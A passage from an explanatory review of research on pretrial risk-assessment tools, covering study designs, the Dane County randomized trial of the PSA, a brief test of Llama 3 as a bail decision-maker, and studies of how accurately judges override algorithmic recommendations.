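| Released | 620, of whom 110 failed | 80, of whom 30 failed |
| Restricted | 130, outcomes if released unknown | 170, outcomes if released unknown |

Only cases where the judge and the tool disagree affect the comparison, because where they agree they are both right or both wrong. In the 80 cases where the judge was more lenient, the outcomes are known. The judge made 30 errors and the tool would have made 50, which is 20 more. In the 130 cases where the judge was harsher, the outcomes are unknown. The tool would have made 130 fewer errors than the judge if all 130 people would have complied, and 130 more if none would have. Overall, the tool alone would have made between 110 fewer errors and 150 more than the judge.

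Data from the advised arm narrow this range. Suppose the judge in that arm released 650 of the 750 people recommended for release, and 120 of them failed while 530 complied. Because people were assigned to the arms at random, the 750 in the unadvised arm should also include at least 120 who would fail and 530 who would comply. So between 10 and 110 of the 130 would have failed, and the range shrinks to between 90 fewer errors and 110 more. To get a single figure, researchers would have to add an assumption or persuade a court to apply some recommendations automatically.

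Researchers can use this method to calculate bounds for a tool that wasn't in the trial, as long as they can produce its recommendations for the same cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with a large language model that no judge in the trial had used.

### Would restricting the defendant have made a difference?

The calculations so far count a restriction as correct whenever the defendant would fail if released, even if cash bail would not have prevented the failure. Imai and colleagues address this by grouping defendants into "principal strata" according to how they would behave under each possible decision.

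| Stratum | If released | If restricted | What good advice would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Complies | Complies | Make restriction less likely |
| Preventable | Fails | Complies | Make restriction more likely |
| Risky | Fails | Fails | Depends on the costs of restriction |

They assume there is no fourth group, those who would fail only if restricted. This is reasonable when restriction means jail, but less so for cash bail. They concede that someone might commit a crime because paying bail left them short of money.

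On this assumption, a randomized trial can reveal the direction of some effects. Advice can change the number of failures only through preventable defendants, because the others behave the same way whatever the judge does. If the advised arm has fewer failures, the judge must have restricted more preventable defendants in that arm than in the unadvised one.

Measuring the size of the effect is much harder, because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions. Imai and colleagues estimate the size of each group by assuming that their data contain everything the judge relied on. This assumption is doubtful because the data leave out the police affidavit and what the lawyers told the judge. They test how much their results would change if a hidden factor influenced both the judge's decision and the person's behaviour, and find them broadly stable, though less certain for women.

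The distinction could matter a lot. For missed court dates in Dane County, they estimate that 67 per cent of defendants were safe, 13 per cent preventable and 20 per cent risky. If those estimates are roughly right, three in five of the people who would miss court on a signature bond would also miss it with bail above $1,000. The simpler method would count restricting them as correct. Principal strata come closer to what a court should want to know, but I would trust the simpler method's numbers more because they need fewer assumptions.

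### When one case affects the next

Randomizing by case assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. This assumption is doubtful when the same judge decides cases with and without advice. After seeing the tool's scores in a few hundred cases, a judge may learn which facts raise the score and start looking for them in cases that come without one. The judge's decisions without advice then start to resemble those made with it, and the trial understates the tool's effect.

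*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) focuses on the possibility that a judge's willingness to follow advice depends on how often it appears. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently may ignore a score available in only half of the cases.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their model. Suppose that when the judge and the tool disagree, the probability that the judge follows the tool is 20 per cent plus 0.4 times the percentage of cases that come with advice. Suppose also that following every recommendation would raise the share of defendants restricted by 25 percentage points. In a trial that gives advice in half the cases, the judge follows the tool in 40 per cent of disagreements, so the measured effect is 0.40 × 25, or 10 points. If the court then adopts the tool for every case, the judge follows it in 60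 per cent of disagreements, and the effect is 15 points.

A trial that shows the score in half of the cases can also overstate the effect of full adoption. This happens if judges have a limited capacity to respond to high-risk warnings, because they will pay less attention to each one when every case comes with a score. Raji and Liu also model judges who lose trust after seeing the tool make mistakes, but they note that this version doesn't fit bail as it stands, because a judge rarely learns the outcome of one case before deciding the next and never learns it for some defendants.

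Imai and colleagues tested for spillovers in Dane County and found no evidence of them. Raji and Liu object, it seems rightly, that the test could not have detected the kind they describe. The test checks whether the order of advised and unadvised cases matters, while keeping the overall share of advised cases the same. After enough cases, the share of advised cases the judge has seen settles at about half, and reordering hardly changes it. Both Dane County papers also limit their analysis to each defendant's first arrest, which rules out effects of a defendant's earlier case on a later one, but not effects of the judge's memory of other defendants' cases.

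None of this shows that spillovers distorted the trial. Raji and Liu simulated other ways of assigning the Dane County cases and found that the estimated effect on decisions could change up to tenfold for non-white women, but changed little for white men. However, the simulated judges followed the model's assumptions about how judges behave, and the data include only 154 cases involving non-white women.

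### Randomizing judges

Researchers can instead give some judges the tool in all their cases and others in none. No judge then carries lessons from advised cases into unadvised ones, and the advised judges work as they would if the court adopted the tool.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that help show what each design can detect. The accuracy figures below are invented.

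| Judge's earlier cases | No advice in this case | Advice in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Never had advice | 80% | 84% |
| Always had advice | 77% | 82% |

- **Immediate effect:** what advice does the first time a judge sees it, here +4 points (84 − 80).
- **Habituation effect:** what changes as the judge gets used to it, here −2 points (82 − 84).
- **Global effect:** the difference between always and never having advice, here +2 points (82 − 80), which is the sum of the first two.
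- **Skilling effect:** what earlier advice does to the judge's unaided decisions, here −3 points (77 − 80).

A court deciding whether to adopt the tool needs to know its global effect, which can be measured by randomizing judges. Randomizing cases instead compares decisions made with and without the tool by a judge who has already been exposed to it. If exposure in half of the cases influences the judge as much as exposure in all of them, the measured benefit would be 82 − 77, or 5 points. More than half of that apparent benefit would come from exposure to the tool having made the judge's unaided decisions worse.

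Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time. They propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, some start on staggered dates and some stop on staggered dates. Comparing new users with long-standing ones shows habituation, and comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows the skilling effect. The tool must stay the same throughout, which would be difficult with a language model that its developer keeps updating.

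The main drawback of randomizing judges is that courts don't have many of them. Judges differ in severity, so a trial with one advised judge and one unadvised judge can't separate the effect of advice from the difference between two people. Adding judges helps, but cases decided by the same judge are still not independent evidence. By a standard formula, if differences between judges account for 5 per cent of the variation in decisions, 20 judges with 100 cases each provide about as much information as 336 independent cases. Randomizing cases avoids most of this loss, because it compares each judge's decisions with and without advice. Even when judges are randomized, an advised judge may influence an unadvised colleague by talking to them.

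### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Where no one has run an experiment, researchers can sometimes use the court's rota. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, about 60 judges took turns to cover a court that never closed. A defendant's judge depended mostly on who was on shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants within a given shift and period.

This helps with selective labels because lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would detain, so their outcomes can be observed. An older method, called contraction, starts with the people the most lenient judges released. The researcher removes those with the highest risk scores until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, then compares the failures among the rest with those among the people the stricter judge released. If lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge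 releases 80, the researcher removes 10 of the 90, and the outcomes of the remaining 80 are all known.

Angelova and colleagues use extrapolation to estimate what the failure rate would have been if the court had followed the algorithm. For example, among the defendants whom the algorithm would release, judges who release 80 per cent might see 10 per cent of those released fail, and judges who release 90 per cent might see 12 per cent fail. A straight line through these points gives an estimate of 14 per cent at full release. They repeat this at different score thresholds and compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a preference for leniency isn't mistaken for poor prediction.

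The estimate depends partly on the type of line fitted to the data. For the whole population of defendants, a straight line gave a failure rate of 14.7 per cent, while a more flexible local fit gave 13.5 per cent. The gap is modest because many judges released nearly everybody with a low score, so the line didn't have to extend far beyond the data. The method also avoids a common assumption in this kind of research, called monotonicity, that a stricter judge detains everyone a more lenient judge would detain, plus some others. That would require all judges to rank defendants equally well, and the judges in this city clearly didn't.

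A more serious concern is that judges can affect defendants' behaviour in ways other than releasing them. Angelova and colleagues report that the judges who outperformed the algorithm were much more likely to order counselling or addiction treatment. If those conditions work, these judges would have fewer failures without predicting them any better.

The design also measures something different from the randomized trials. Every judge in the study had the algorithm's advice, so the study compares judges who had the advice with the algorithm alone. It can't show how the same judges would have decided without the advice. A judge who does worse than the algorithm may still do better than they would have done unaided.

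### Score cut-offs

Recommendations often change at a cut-off score. A regression discontinuity design compares defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, on the assumption that they are otherwise alike. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the recommendation switched from release to detention when the score for new arrests rose from 5 to 6, and the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points.

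The same calculation used in a randomized trial should work here. If the share of people who would comply if released is the same on both sides of the cut-off, a fall in the number who are released and comply means an equal rise in false positives.

The assumption is more believable when the scale has small steps. The six levels that judges saw in this city summarized a scale of 0 to 30 points, so researchers can compare people whose scores differ by about a point. The PSA is much coarser. In the earlier example, the defendant crossed the threshold for cash bail by missing a second court date, which is a good reason for a judge to treat that defendant differently even without a tool. The design also fails if staff who enter the data can adjust a defendant's score to move it across the threshold.

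Even a clean comparison measures only the effect of one recommendation relative to another, for people near the cut-off. It doesn't measure the effect of giving judges advice at all. In this city, the displayed score changed at the same point as the recommendation, so the drop in releases could be a response to either. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) isolated the effect of the recommendation using a natural experiment in which bail judges received one in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent in marginal cases, which suggests that judges don't respond only to the prediction.

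### Before and after adoption

When a whole court adopts a tool at once, researchers can compare its decisions before and after, but something else that changed at the same time could also have affected those decisions. A difference-in-differences design therefore subtracts the change in courts that did not adopt the tool. If the release rate rises from 60 to 70 per cent in adopting courts and from 62 to 67 per cent in the others, the estimated effect is 10 − 5, or 5 percentage points.

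This design assumes that without the tool, release rates in both groups of courts would have changed by the same amount. The courts can otherwise differ. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before adoption, but this doesn't prove that they would have continued to match. For example, a county may adopt a risk score because its jail is overcrowded, and overcrowding is itself a reason to release more people. Counties also tend to introduce tools alongside other reforms, such as new bail rules or more public defenders, and the design can't separate the tool's effect from that of a reform introduced in the same month.

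Measuring judges' errors also requires assuming that the share of would-be compliers followed the same trend in both groups. Suppose that police in the adopting counties start giving low-risk suspects a court date instead of arresting them. Fewer would-be compliers then reach the judge, so fewer defendants are released and comply. The formula would count this as a rise in false positives, even if the judges treated every remaining defendant as before.

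This design measures the effects of adoption in practice, after judges have got used to the tool and lawyers have learned to argue about the score. A trial in which one judge sees a printout in every other case can't measure that. But the result includes everyone's response to the tool, not only the judge's use of the advice.

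## What did the randomized trial in Dane County find?

According to Imai and colleagues, the Dane County trial was the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal cases. Seeing the PSA moved decisions slightly towards its recommendations, but no analysis of the trial has found that the decisions became more accurate. The advice changed so few decisions that the trial had little chance of detecting an improvement, so this result is weaker evidence against the tool than it may seem.

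### Who decided, and what they saw

The academic papers use "judge" for the official who decided the cases, while the county's reports use "commissioner". Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the same person decided cases with and without the PSA, so the results may describe one person's habits. However, Greiner and colleagues mention commissioners in the plural.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff showed the PSA printout in even-numbered cases and withheld it in odd-numbered ones. Most of the published analysis uses only the first 12 months of cases, with a year of follow-up. Those cases included 2,262 arrests, or 1,891 after the researchers kept only each person's first. The researchers recorded whether each defendant missed court and whether the police arrested them again, for any crime or for a violent one.

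The trial tested more than the effect of a score on the commissioner. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary of the trial's final report, that the prosecutor and the defence lawyer also had the printout. It may therefore have changed what they argued. Prosecutors also told Greiner and colleagues that county staff sometimes searched criminal records more thoroughly than the prosecutors themselves did, so the printout may have given everyone better facts as well as a prediction.

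The printout also affected supervision after release. Commissioners rarely specified a level of supervision when they referred someone to the county's pretrial office. The office used the tool's recommended level if the case had a printout, and its own judgement otherwise. The analysis assumes that the printout can change defendants' behaviour only by changing the choice of bond, but it could also do so by changing their supervision.

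The tool also had limited room to help. The commissioner could look up a defendant's record on a computer even without a printout, and ordinarily ordered a signature bond whenever the prosecutor agreed to one.

### How far decisions moved

In a 2024 draft of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues give the number of cases in which the commissioner and the tool agreed.

| | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
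|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Commissioner more lenient than the tool | 195 | 162 |
| Commissioner harsher than the tool | 89 | 70 |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |
| Disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Showing the printout reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.7 to 9.6. The paper's figure for how often the judge went against recommendations, slightly more than 30 per cent, matches the cases where the commissioner hadn't seen them. When staff showed the recommendations, the commissioner overrode 24.5 per cent of them, and 70 per cent of those overrides were more lenient than the recommendation.

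Recommendations of cash bail had a larger effect on the commissioner's decisions than recommendations of signature bonds. The commissioner's decisions matched 52 per cent of cash bail recommendations when staff showed them and 43 per cent when staff withheld them. For signature bonds, the figures were 89 and 85 per cent.

These changes almost exactly cancelled out, so the printout changed who got cash bail more than how many people got it. The commissioner ordered 705 signature bonds with the printout and 705 without it. This explains why the papers seem to conflict. Imai and colleagues looked at how often the commissioner chose each kind of bond and reported little overall effect, while Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at agreement and found a clear effect.

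The full 30 months of data show the same modest shift. Danser and colleagues report that, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, the commissioner gave signature bonds to 45 per cent with the printout and 58 per cent without it. Most of the difference was in cash bail of $500 or less, which was set for 30 per cent with the printout and 19 per cent without it.

### Did decisions become more accurate?

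Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in false negatives, false positives or total errors, either overall or separately for white, non-white, male and female defendants. They present the estimates in a graph, but readers can calculate rough versions from the counts in Imai and colleagues' paper, because the unknown number of false positives cancels out when they subtract one group's results from the other's.

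| Change per 1,000 cases when staff showed the printout | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | +2 | −11 | +8 |
| False positives | +6 | −7 | +12 |
| Total errors | +8 | −17 | +20 |
| 95% confidence interval for total errors | −66 to +81 | −90 to +55 | −30 to +70 |

(The totals use unrounded figures.) The data behind the table later changed. Imai and colleagues recorded missed court dates in 29 per cent of the 1,891 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using what they call a slightly updated version of the data, recorded a much lower share, 18 per cent. Their estimates also adjust for the characteristics of each case, which should narrow the intervals a little.

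Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, which seems generous given how few decisions the advice changed. If the printout only ever moved decisions towards the recommendation, it changed about 56 per 1,000. Even if every change had corrected an error, the improvement would have been smaller than the margin of error for new arrests, about 73 per 1,000 in each direction.

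A more realistic benefit would be much harder to detect. Suppose that 60 per cent of the changes corrected an error and 40 per cent introduced one. Errors would then fall by about 11 per 1,000, and a trial would need roughly 160,000 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. The full Dane County trial had about two and a half times as many cases as the interim data, which is still far too few.

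So the trial can rule out a large improvement, though one was already unlikely because so few decisions changed. It can't show whether the printout was slightly useful, useless, or slightly harmful.

Missed court dates are the fairest test of these decisions, because Wisconsin law limits cash bail to the amount necessary to make the defendant appear in court, and Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner focused mainly on the risk of a missed court date. The estimate for missed court dates is close to zero. The main text of the final paper gives results only for new arrests.

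In their early analysis, Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the printout made the commissioner more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter towards men who posed a risk of violent crime. Even without the printout, the commissioner seemed more likely to set cash bail for a man than for a woman at the same estimated risk, and the printout appeared to widen that gap. The printout had no significant effect on the gap between white and non-white men.

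The evidence about women is weak. The share of women given signature bonds rose from 79 to 84 per cent with the printout, and nearly all of the rise came from 154 non-white women. Among them, the commissioner set cash bail for 17 of 81 without the printout and 6 of 73 with it. With so few cases and so many subgroups to compare, this difference could easily be due to chance. The county had adopted risk assessment partly because of concern about racial disparities, but Danser and colleagues report no effect on racial fairness in the full trial.

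### Would the tool have done better alone?

The tool recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the commissioner set it in about 25 per cent. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that applying the recommendations automatically would have produced substantially more false positives than the commissioner's decisions did, with generally no significant difference in false negatives. For non-white defendants, it would also have produced significantly more errors in total.

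The result is clearest for violent arrests. In 195 cases without the printout, the commissioner ordered a signature bond and the tool recommended cash bail. In Imai and colleagues' data, only 36 of all the people released on signature bonds in cases without the printout were arrested for a violent crime. If all 36 were among the 195, the tool would have avoided 36 false negatives and added 159 false positives, a net increase of 123 errors. The tool was more lenient than the commissioner in another 89 cases. Even if it was right about all of them, it would still have made 34 more errors than the commissioner.

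But this comparison almost always favors the more lenient decision. Only about 5 per cent of defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so ordering a signature bond for everybody would have done better than both the tool and the commissioner. The result is mainly a reason not to set cash bail on the basis of a rare event.

For the more common outcomes, the answer depends on how serious one error is relative to the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how serious an unnecessary cash bail must be, compared with a release that ends badly, before the data clearly favour the commissioner over the tool.

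| Outcome | Commissioner clearly better if a false positive costs at least |
|---|---|
| Missed court | 1.63 times as much as a false negative |
| New arrest | 1.78 times as much |
| New violent arrest | 0.35 times as much |

Below these values the comparison was inconclusive. The data did not clearly favour the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. This is a poor result for the PSA, but the paper's headline claim that the algorithm is less accurate than the judge is slightly overstated. If a new arrest and an unnecessary cash bail are equally bad, the data don't show which of the two made fewer errors overall.

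Imai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method, estimating how each defendant would behave under each kind of bond. Unless a failure was considered much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision, a signature bond was the best choice for the vast majority of defendants, including those for whom the tool recommended cash bail. They call the recommendation only mildly informative. They also point out that the commissioner's decisions may have been too harsh, which a comparison between the commissioner and the tool can't show.

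### A language model in the commissioner's place

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open-source language model from Meta, on the same cases. They told the model that it was a judge in Dane County and instructed it to release the person if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high, and to set cash bail if the risks of a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime were too high. They then listed 12 characteristics of the defendant, drawn from the PSA's inputs, and asked for a 0 or a 1 followed by a detailed explanation. They used a setting that makes the model give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt.

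Llama 3's decisions were also harsher than the commissioner's. They would have produced substantially more false positives, overall and in every subgroup, and the difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

This result is only weak evidence of what language models can do in court. The researchers tested one model, which is now old, with one prompt. The model didn't get the police affidavit or hear the lawyers, so it lacked the information that might give a language model an advantage over a points system. The prompt didn't include how common each outcome was, and it listed three risks that favoured cash bail but only one that favoured release. A model might well set bail less often if the prompt included the fact that three-quarters of defendants are not arrested again. No commissioner read Llama 3's explanations, so the test can't show whether they would have improved anyone's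 decisions.

### When to show the advice, and when to follow it

Advice that makes no difference on average could still help in some cases and hurt in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore searched for a rule, based on the three PSA scores, for when staff should show the printout. They required that if staff showed it at one level of risk, they also show it at every higher level. When the researchers used new arrests as the outcome, the best rule was to show the printout only when the scores for missed court and new arrest were relatively high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. About 300 of the 1,891 defendants had that flag, so under this rule the commissioner would decide at least five cases in six without advice.

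Under a second rule, the commissioner should simply follow the tool's recommendation only if doing so would reduce errors even under the least favourable assumption about the outcomes that are missing from the data. This rule again selected only defendants with high scores and a violence flag.

The gains are small. Showing the printout selectively would prevent about 10 errors per 1,000 cases compared with never showing it, and the second rule improves the worst case by about 4 per 1,000. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rules that performed best on the same data.

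The appendix to the 2024 draft reveals a more serious problem. The researchers also tested the reverse requirement, that a rule showing the advice at one level of risk must also show it at every lower level. For new arrests, the best rule of this kind prevented 8.5 errors per 1,000, almost as many as the recommended one. For missed court dates, the best such rule prevented 32, compared with about 1 for the best rule that favours high scores. The data therefore give little reason to reserve the PSA for extreme cases, and for missed court dates, the outcome most relevant to cash bail, they favour showing it at lower scores instead.

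A rule that relies on the violence flag also depends on judges trusting that flag. In Dane County, circuit judges could consult the printouts when they reviewed bail later in a case, but few did. One who did told the researchers that he focused on the two six-point scores and the past events they were based on. He paid little attention to the recommendation or the violence flag, because he didn't know how the flag was calculated.

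### The full trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025, more than a year after the county received the final report, but they used only the interim data, which covered about 40 per cent of the cases. Danser and colleagues cover the whole trial, with two years of follow-up, and ask instead whether the printout changed what happened to defendants. Police rearrested 28 per cent of defendants in cases with the printout and 27 per cent in cases without it. The printout had no significant effect on violent arrests, missed court dates or days in jail before the case ended.

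Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that cash bail had little effect on defendants' behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if cash bail were set, and that the rest would behave the same either way. If so, even an excellent tool could hardly have reduced crime by changing bail decisions. At that rate, changing 56 decisions per 1,000 would affect the behaviour of about three people, unless the printout helped the commissioner identify the defendants whom bail would deter.

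That is lower than Imai and colleagues' interim estimate of 13 per cent for missed court dates. But if either figure is roughly right, the lack of any effect on arrests is weak evidence about the quality of the commissioner's decisions. A commissioner could make better decisions without preventing any crime, by no longer setting bail for people who would have complied anyway.

The other explanation is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail, the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. This comparison could understate the tool's accuracy because it leaves out people who never left jail, who may have been the riskiest. The county also sent text reminders of court dates, which might have helped people with high scores most.

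If the PSA did predict poorly, we can't learn much from the trial about how a commissioner would use a better tool. The trial would show only that weak advice, given to an official who already had most of the same facts, made no measurable difference. Danser and colleagues planned to check whether both explanations also hold in the other places where they are running randomized studies of the PSA.

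## Are judges right when they override a tool?

In Dane County, automatically following the tool's recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner's decisions did. But studies of larger courts suggest that most judges predict misconduct less accurately than an algorithm, although a minority predict it more accurately.

### A simulated court in New York

The best-known argument for using algorithms in bail decisions rests on a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases to predict whether a defendant would miss court. They then simulated a court that ranked all defendants by the model's predicted risk and jailed those at the top until it had jailed as many people as the judges did. It therefore jailed some high-risk defendants whom the judges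 had released, and released some lower-risk defendants whom they had jailed. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, the court could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime.

The reduction in "crime" included missed court dates. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's policy digest of the 2017 working paper, reports that missed court dates fell by 24.7 per cent and other crime by 11.1 per cent. The judges' clearest errors involved the 1 per cent of defendants with the highest predicted risk. Judges released about half of this group, although its members missed court at 3.6 times the average rate. The gains did not depend on jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants. When the researchers capped those groups' share of the jailed population at their share of all defendants, missed court dates still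 fell by 23.0 per cent.

These figures assume that the court applies the ranking in every case. No judge saw the model's predictions, and according to the digest, even a perfect model would achieve nothing if judges were unwilling to use it. In Dane County, showing the commissioner the printout reduced disagreements with the tool by slightly less than a fifth. If New York's judges followed the model in a random fifth of the cases where they disagreed with it, missed court dates would fall by about 5 per cent instead of 24.7 per cent. They would fall further if the judges could tell when to defer to the model.

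The simulation also favours the algorithm more than the Dane County comparison does, because Kleinberg and colleagues compared the model with judges at the same detention rate. In Dane County, researchers compared the commissioner's decisions with the tool's recommendations as written, which called for cash bail more often than the commissioner set it. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still do worse in that comparison if its designers chose too strict a rule for turning scores into recommendations.

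### Mistakes that preferences can't explain

Judges may have facts or aims that the data leave out, so disagreeing with a model doesn't prove that they predicted badly. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test that allows for both and looks for decisions by one judge that contradict each other.

Suppose a judge releases some defendants from the highest-risk group, and 35 per cent of them miss court. The same judge jails some defendants of the same race and age group whose predicted risk is very low. Based on the records of more lenient judges, at most 20 per cent of those jailed would have missed court. A judge who accepts a 35 per cent risk has no reason to jail people whose risk is at most 20 per cent. Strictness can't explain this, because a strict judge would have jailed the high-risk defendants too. Nor can good use of private information,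 because the people released would then have turned out safer than the people jailed.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports results for the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013. Five to eight of them (20 to 32 per cent) failed the test, depending on which characteristics the researchers allowed to affect a judge's preferences. The true share who make systematic mistakes could be much higher, because a judge can predict badly without contradicting themselves clearly enough to fail. When the researchers counted rearrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64 per cent failed.

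The exact percentages deserve some caution because they probably depend partly on how the researchers grouped the cases. Allowing for more kinds of preference should make the test easier to pass, yet allowing for both race and felony charges gave 32 per cent, while allowing for race alone gave 24 per cent. New York also changed its bail law in 2019, so current judges may behave differently.

For every judge who failed, the largest contradiction involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. All 25 judges passed when the researchers tested only defendants in the middle three fifths. The judges who failed treated low-risk and high-risk people too much alike. The researchers found this using a model with an AUC of only 0.69, about the same as ordinary pretrial tools, so a tool with an unremarkable standalone score can still correct some judges in some cases.

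How much authority a court should give an algorithm depends partly on which cases it would decide. In a 2022 draft of his article, Rambachan simulated using an algorithm in place of the judges who had failed his test for systematic prediction mistakes. He scored the results on the rate of missed court dates among released defendants and the detention rate, with lower rates scoring better. When the algorithm replaced these judges only for defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, the score never fell, and it rose by as much as 20 per cent. When the algorithm replaced them in every case, the score could fall by as much as 25 per cent, depending on the weight given to each outcome.

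These are worst-case scores, the lowest values compatible with the data. They probably understate the algorithm's performance, because it would release some people whose behaviour nobody has observed. Even so, they are a good reason not to treat some judges' mistakes as an argument for automating everything. The Dane County data gave little support for reserving advice for extreme cases, but they covered far fewer than the 243,118 cases these 25 New York judges heard.

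### How 62 judges used their discretion

Unlike the two New York studies, the study by Angelova and colleagues includes cases in which judges overrode the algorithm being tested. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges received a score and a recommendation in every case. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended. The researchers could therefore read most of what the judges knew, which is rare in this field.

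The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. The tool recommended release far more often, so per 1,000 cases the judges made about 100 decisions that were harsher than its advice and 86 that were more lenient. Some of the harsher decisions may have been accidental, because the researchers counted defendants who couldn't pay bail as detained, even if the judge had expected them to go free.

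Angelova and colleagues measured the quality of overrides by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, and 17 per cent of those released miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores and 14 per cent of them missed court or were arrested again, the judge's discretion would have raised that rate by 3 percentage points.

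The method scores all of a judge's releases together, so it measures the net effect of the judge's overrides. A judge with a poor result may still have made many good overrides. The intervals below are approximate, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Result | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 78% to 100% |
| Judges who did worse than releasing people at random | 69% | 42% to 97% |
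| Average effect of discretion on the failure rate | +2.4 points | +1.4 to +3.4 points |

The first result is fairly secure. The figure was 87 per cent when the researchers relied less on extrapolation to fill in the missing outcomes. The differences between judges also persisted, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's performance in the first and second halves of the period after adjustment for statistical noise, so luck can't explain most of the differences.

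The claim that most judges did worse than chance is much less certain. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 per cent failed, while the researchers estimate that 14.7 per cent would have failed if everybody had been released. For every 1,000 defendants, the judges released 830, of whom about 132 failed. If they had released all 1,000, about 147 would have failed. The 170 people they jailed would therefore have added only about 15 failures, a rate of about 9 per cent. On these figures, the judges jailed people who were safer on average than those they released.

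The data can't establish such an extraordinary failure, because the estimate of 14.7 per cent has a margin of error of about 2 points. At the top of that range, about 20 per cent of the jailed defendants would have failed, which would make them riskier than the people the judges released. Even on the researchers' central estimate, releasing everybody would have increased the number of failures, because more people would have been free to fail.

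### What the better judges knew

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups to find out why some did better. They put a judge in the weaker group if there was at least a 90 per cent probability that the judge had done worse than the algorithm, and in the better group otherwise. The better group therefore includes some judges who probably did worse than the algorithm. Even so, its overall failure rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

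The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Differences in how they used the recorded facts explain little of the gap in their accuracy. The researchers trained one model to copy the better judges' release decisions from the facts available to the algorithm, and another to copy the weaker judges' decisions. The two models were almost equally accurate. The better judges were more accurate than the model trained to copy them, while the weaker judges were less accurate than a model that consistently imitated their own decisions.

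The remaining difference must come mainly from information the algorithm didn't use, some of which was in the written reports. The weaker judges were much less likely than the better ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, even though both predicted misconduct.

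The groups also imposed different conditions. At the same risk score, the weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set monetary bail. The better judges were about 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. Setting bail well requires knowing what a defendant can afford, which the reports didn't include. Part of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they imposed rather than from better prediction.

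Irrelevant events seem to have affected the weaker judges more. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. The judge had usually not released that person, so the case revealed almost nothing about the next defendant. A graph in NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), shows the weaker judges' rate about 12 points below normal at its lowest.

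The difference between the groups is just short of statistical significance, but the drop in release rates across all judges is clear. Nearly all of the drop was among non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 points, compared with less than 1 point for white defendants.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, those in the better group said they gave less weight to race when deciding whether to set monetary bail, and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The sample is small, and judges may not describe their reasoning accurately, but the answers fit the court records.

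These findings suggest that judges can add information by overriding a tool, but that most add more error than information. They also suggest that the judge using a tool can matter more than the choice of tool. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's simple points system with a machine-learning model like the one Kleinberg and colleagues used, the simulated failure rate fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The gap between the better and weaker judges was about 5 percentage points. Sorting judges by their estimated performance probably exaggerates that gap, but it would have to shrink by more than 90% to match the gain from the better model.

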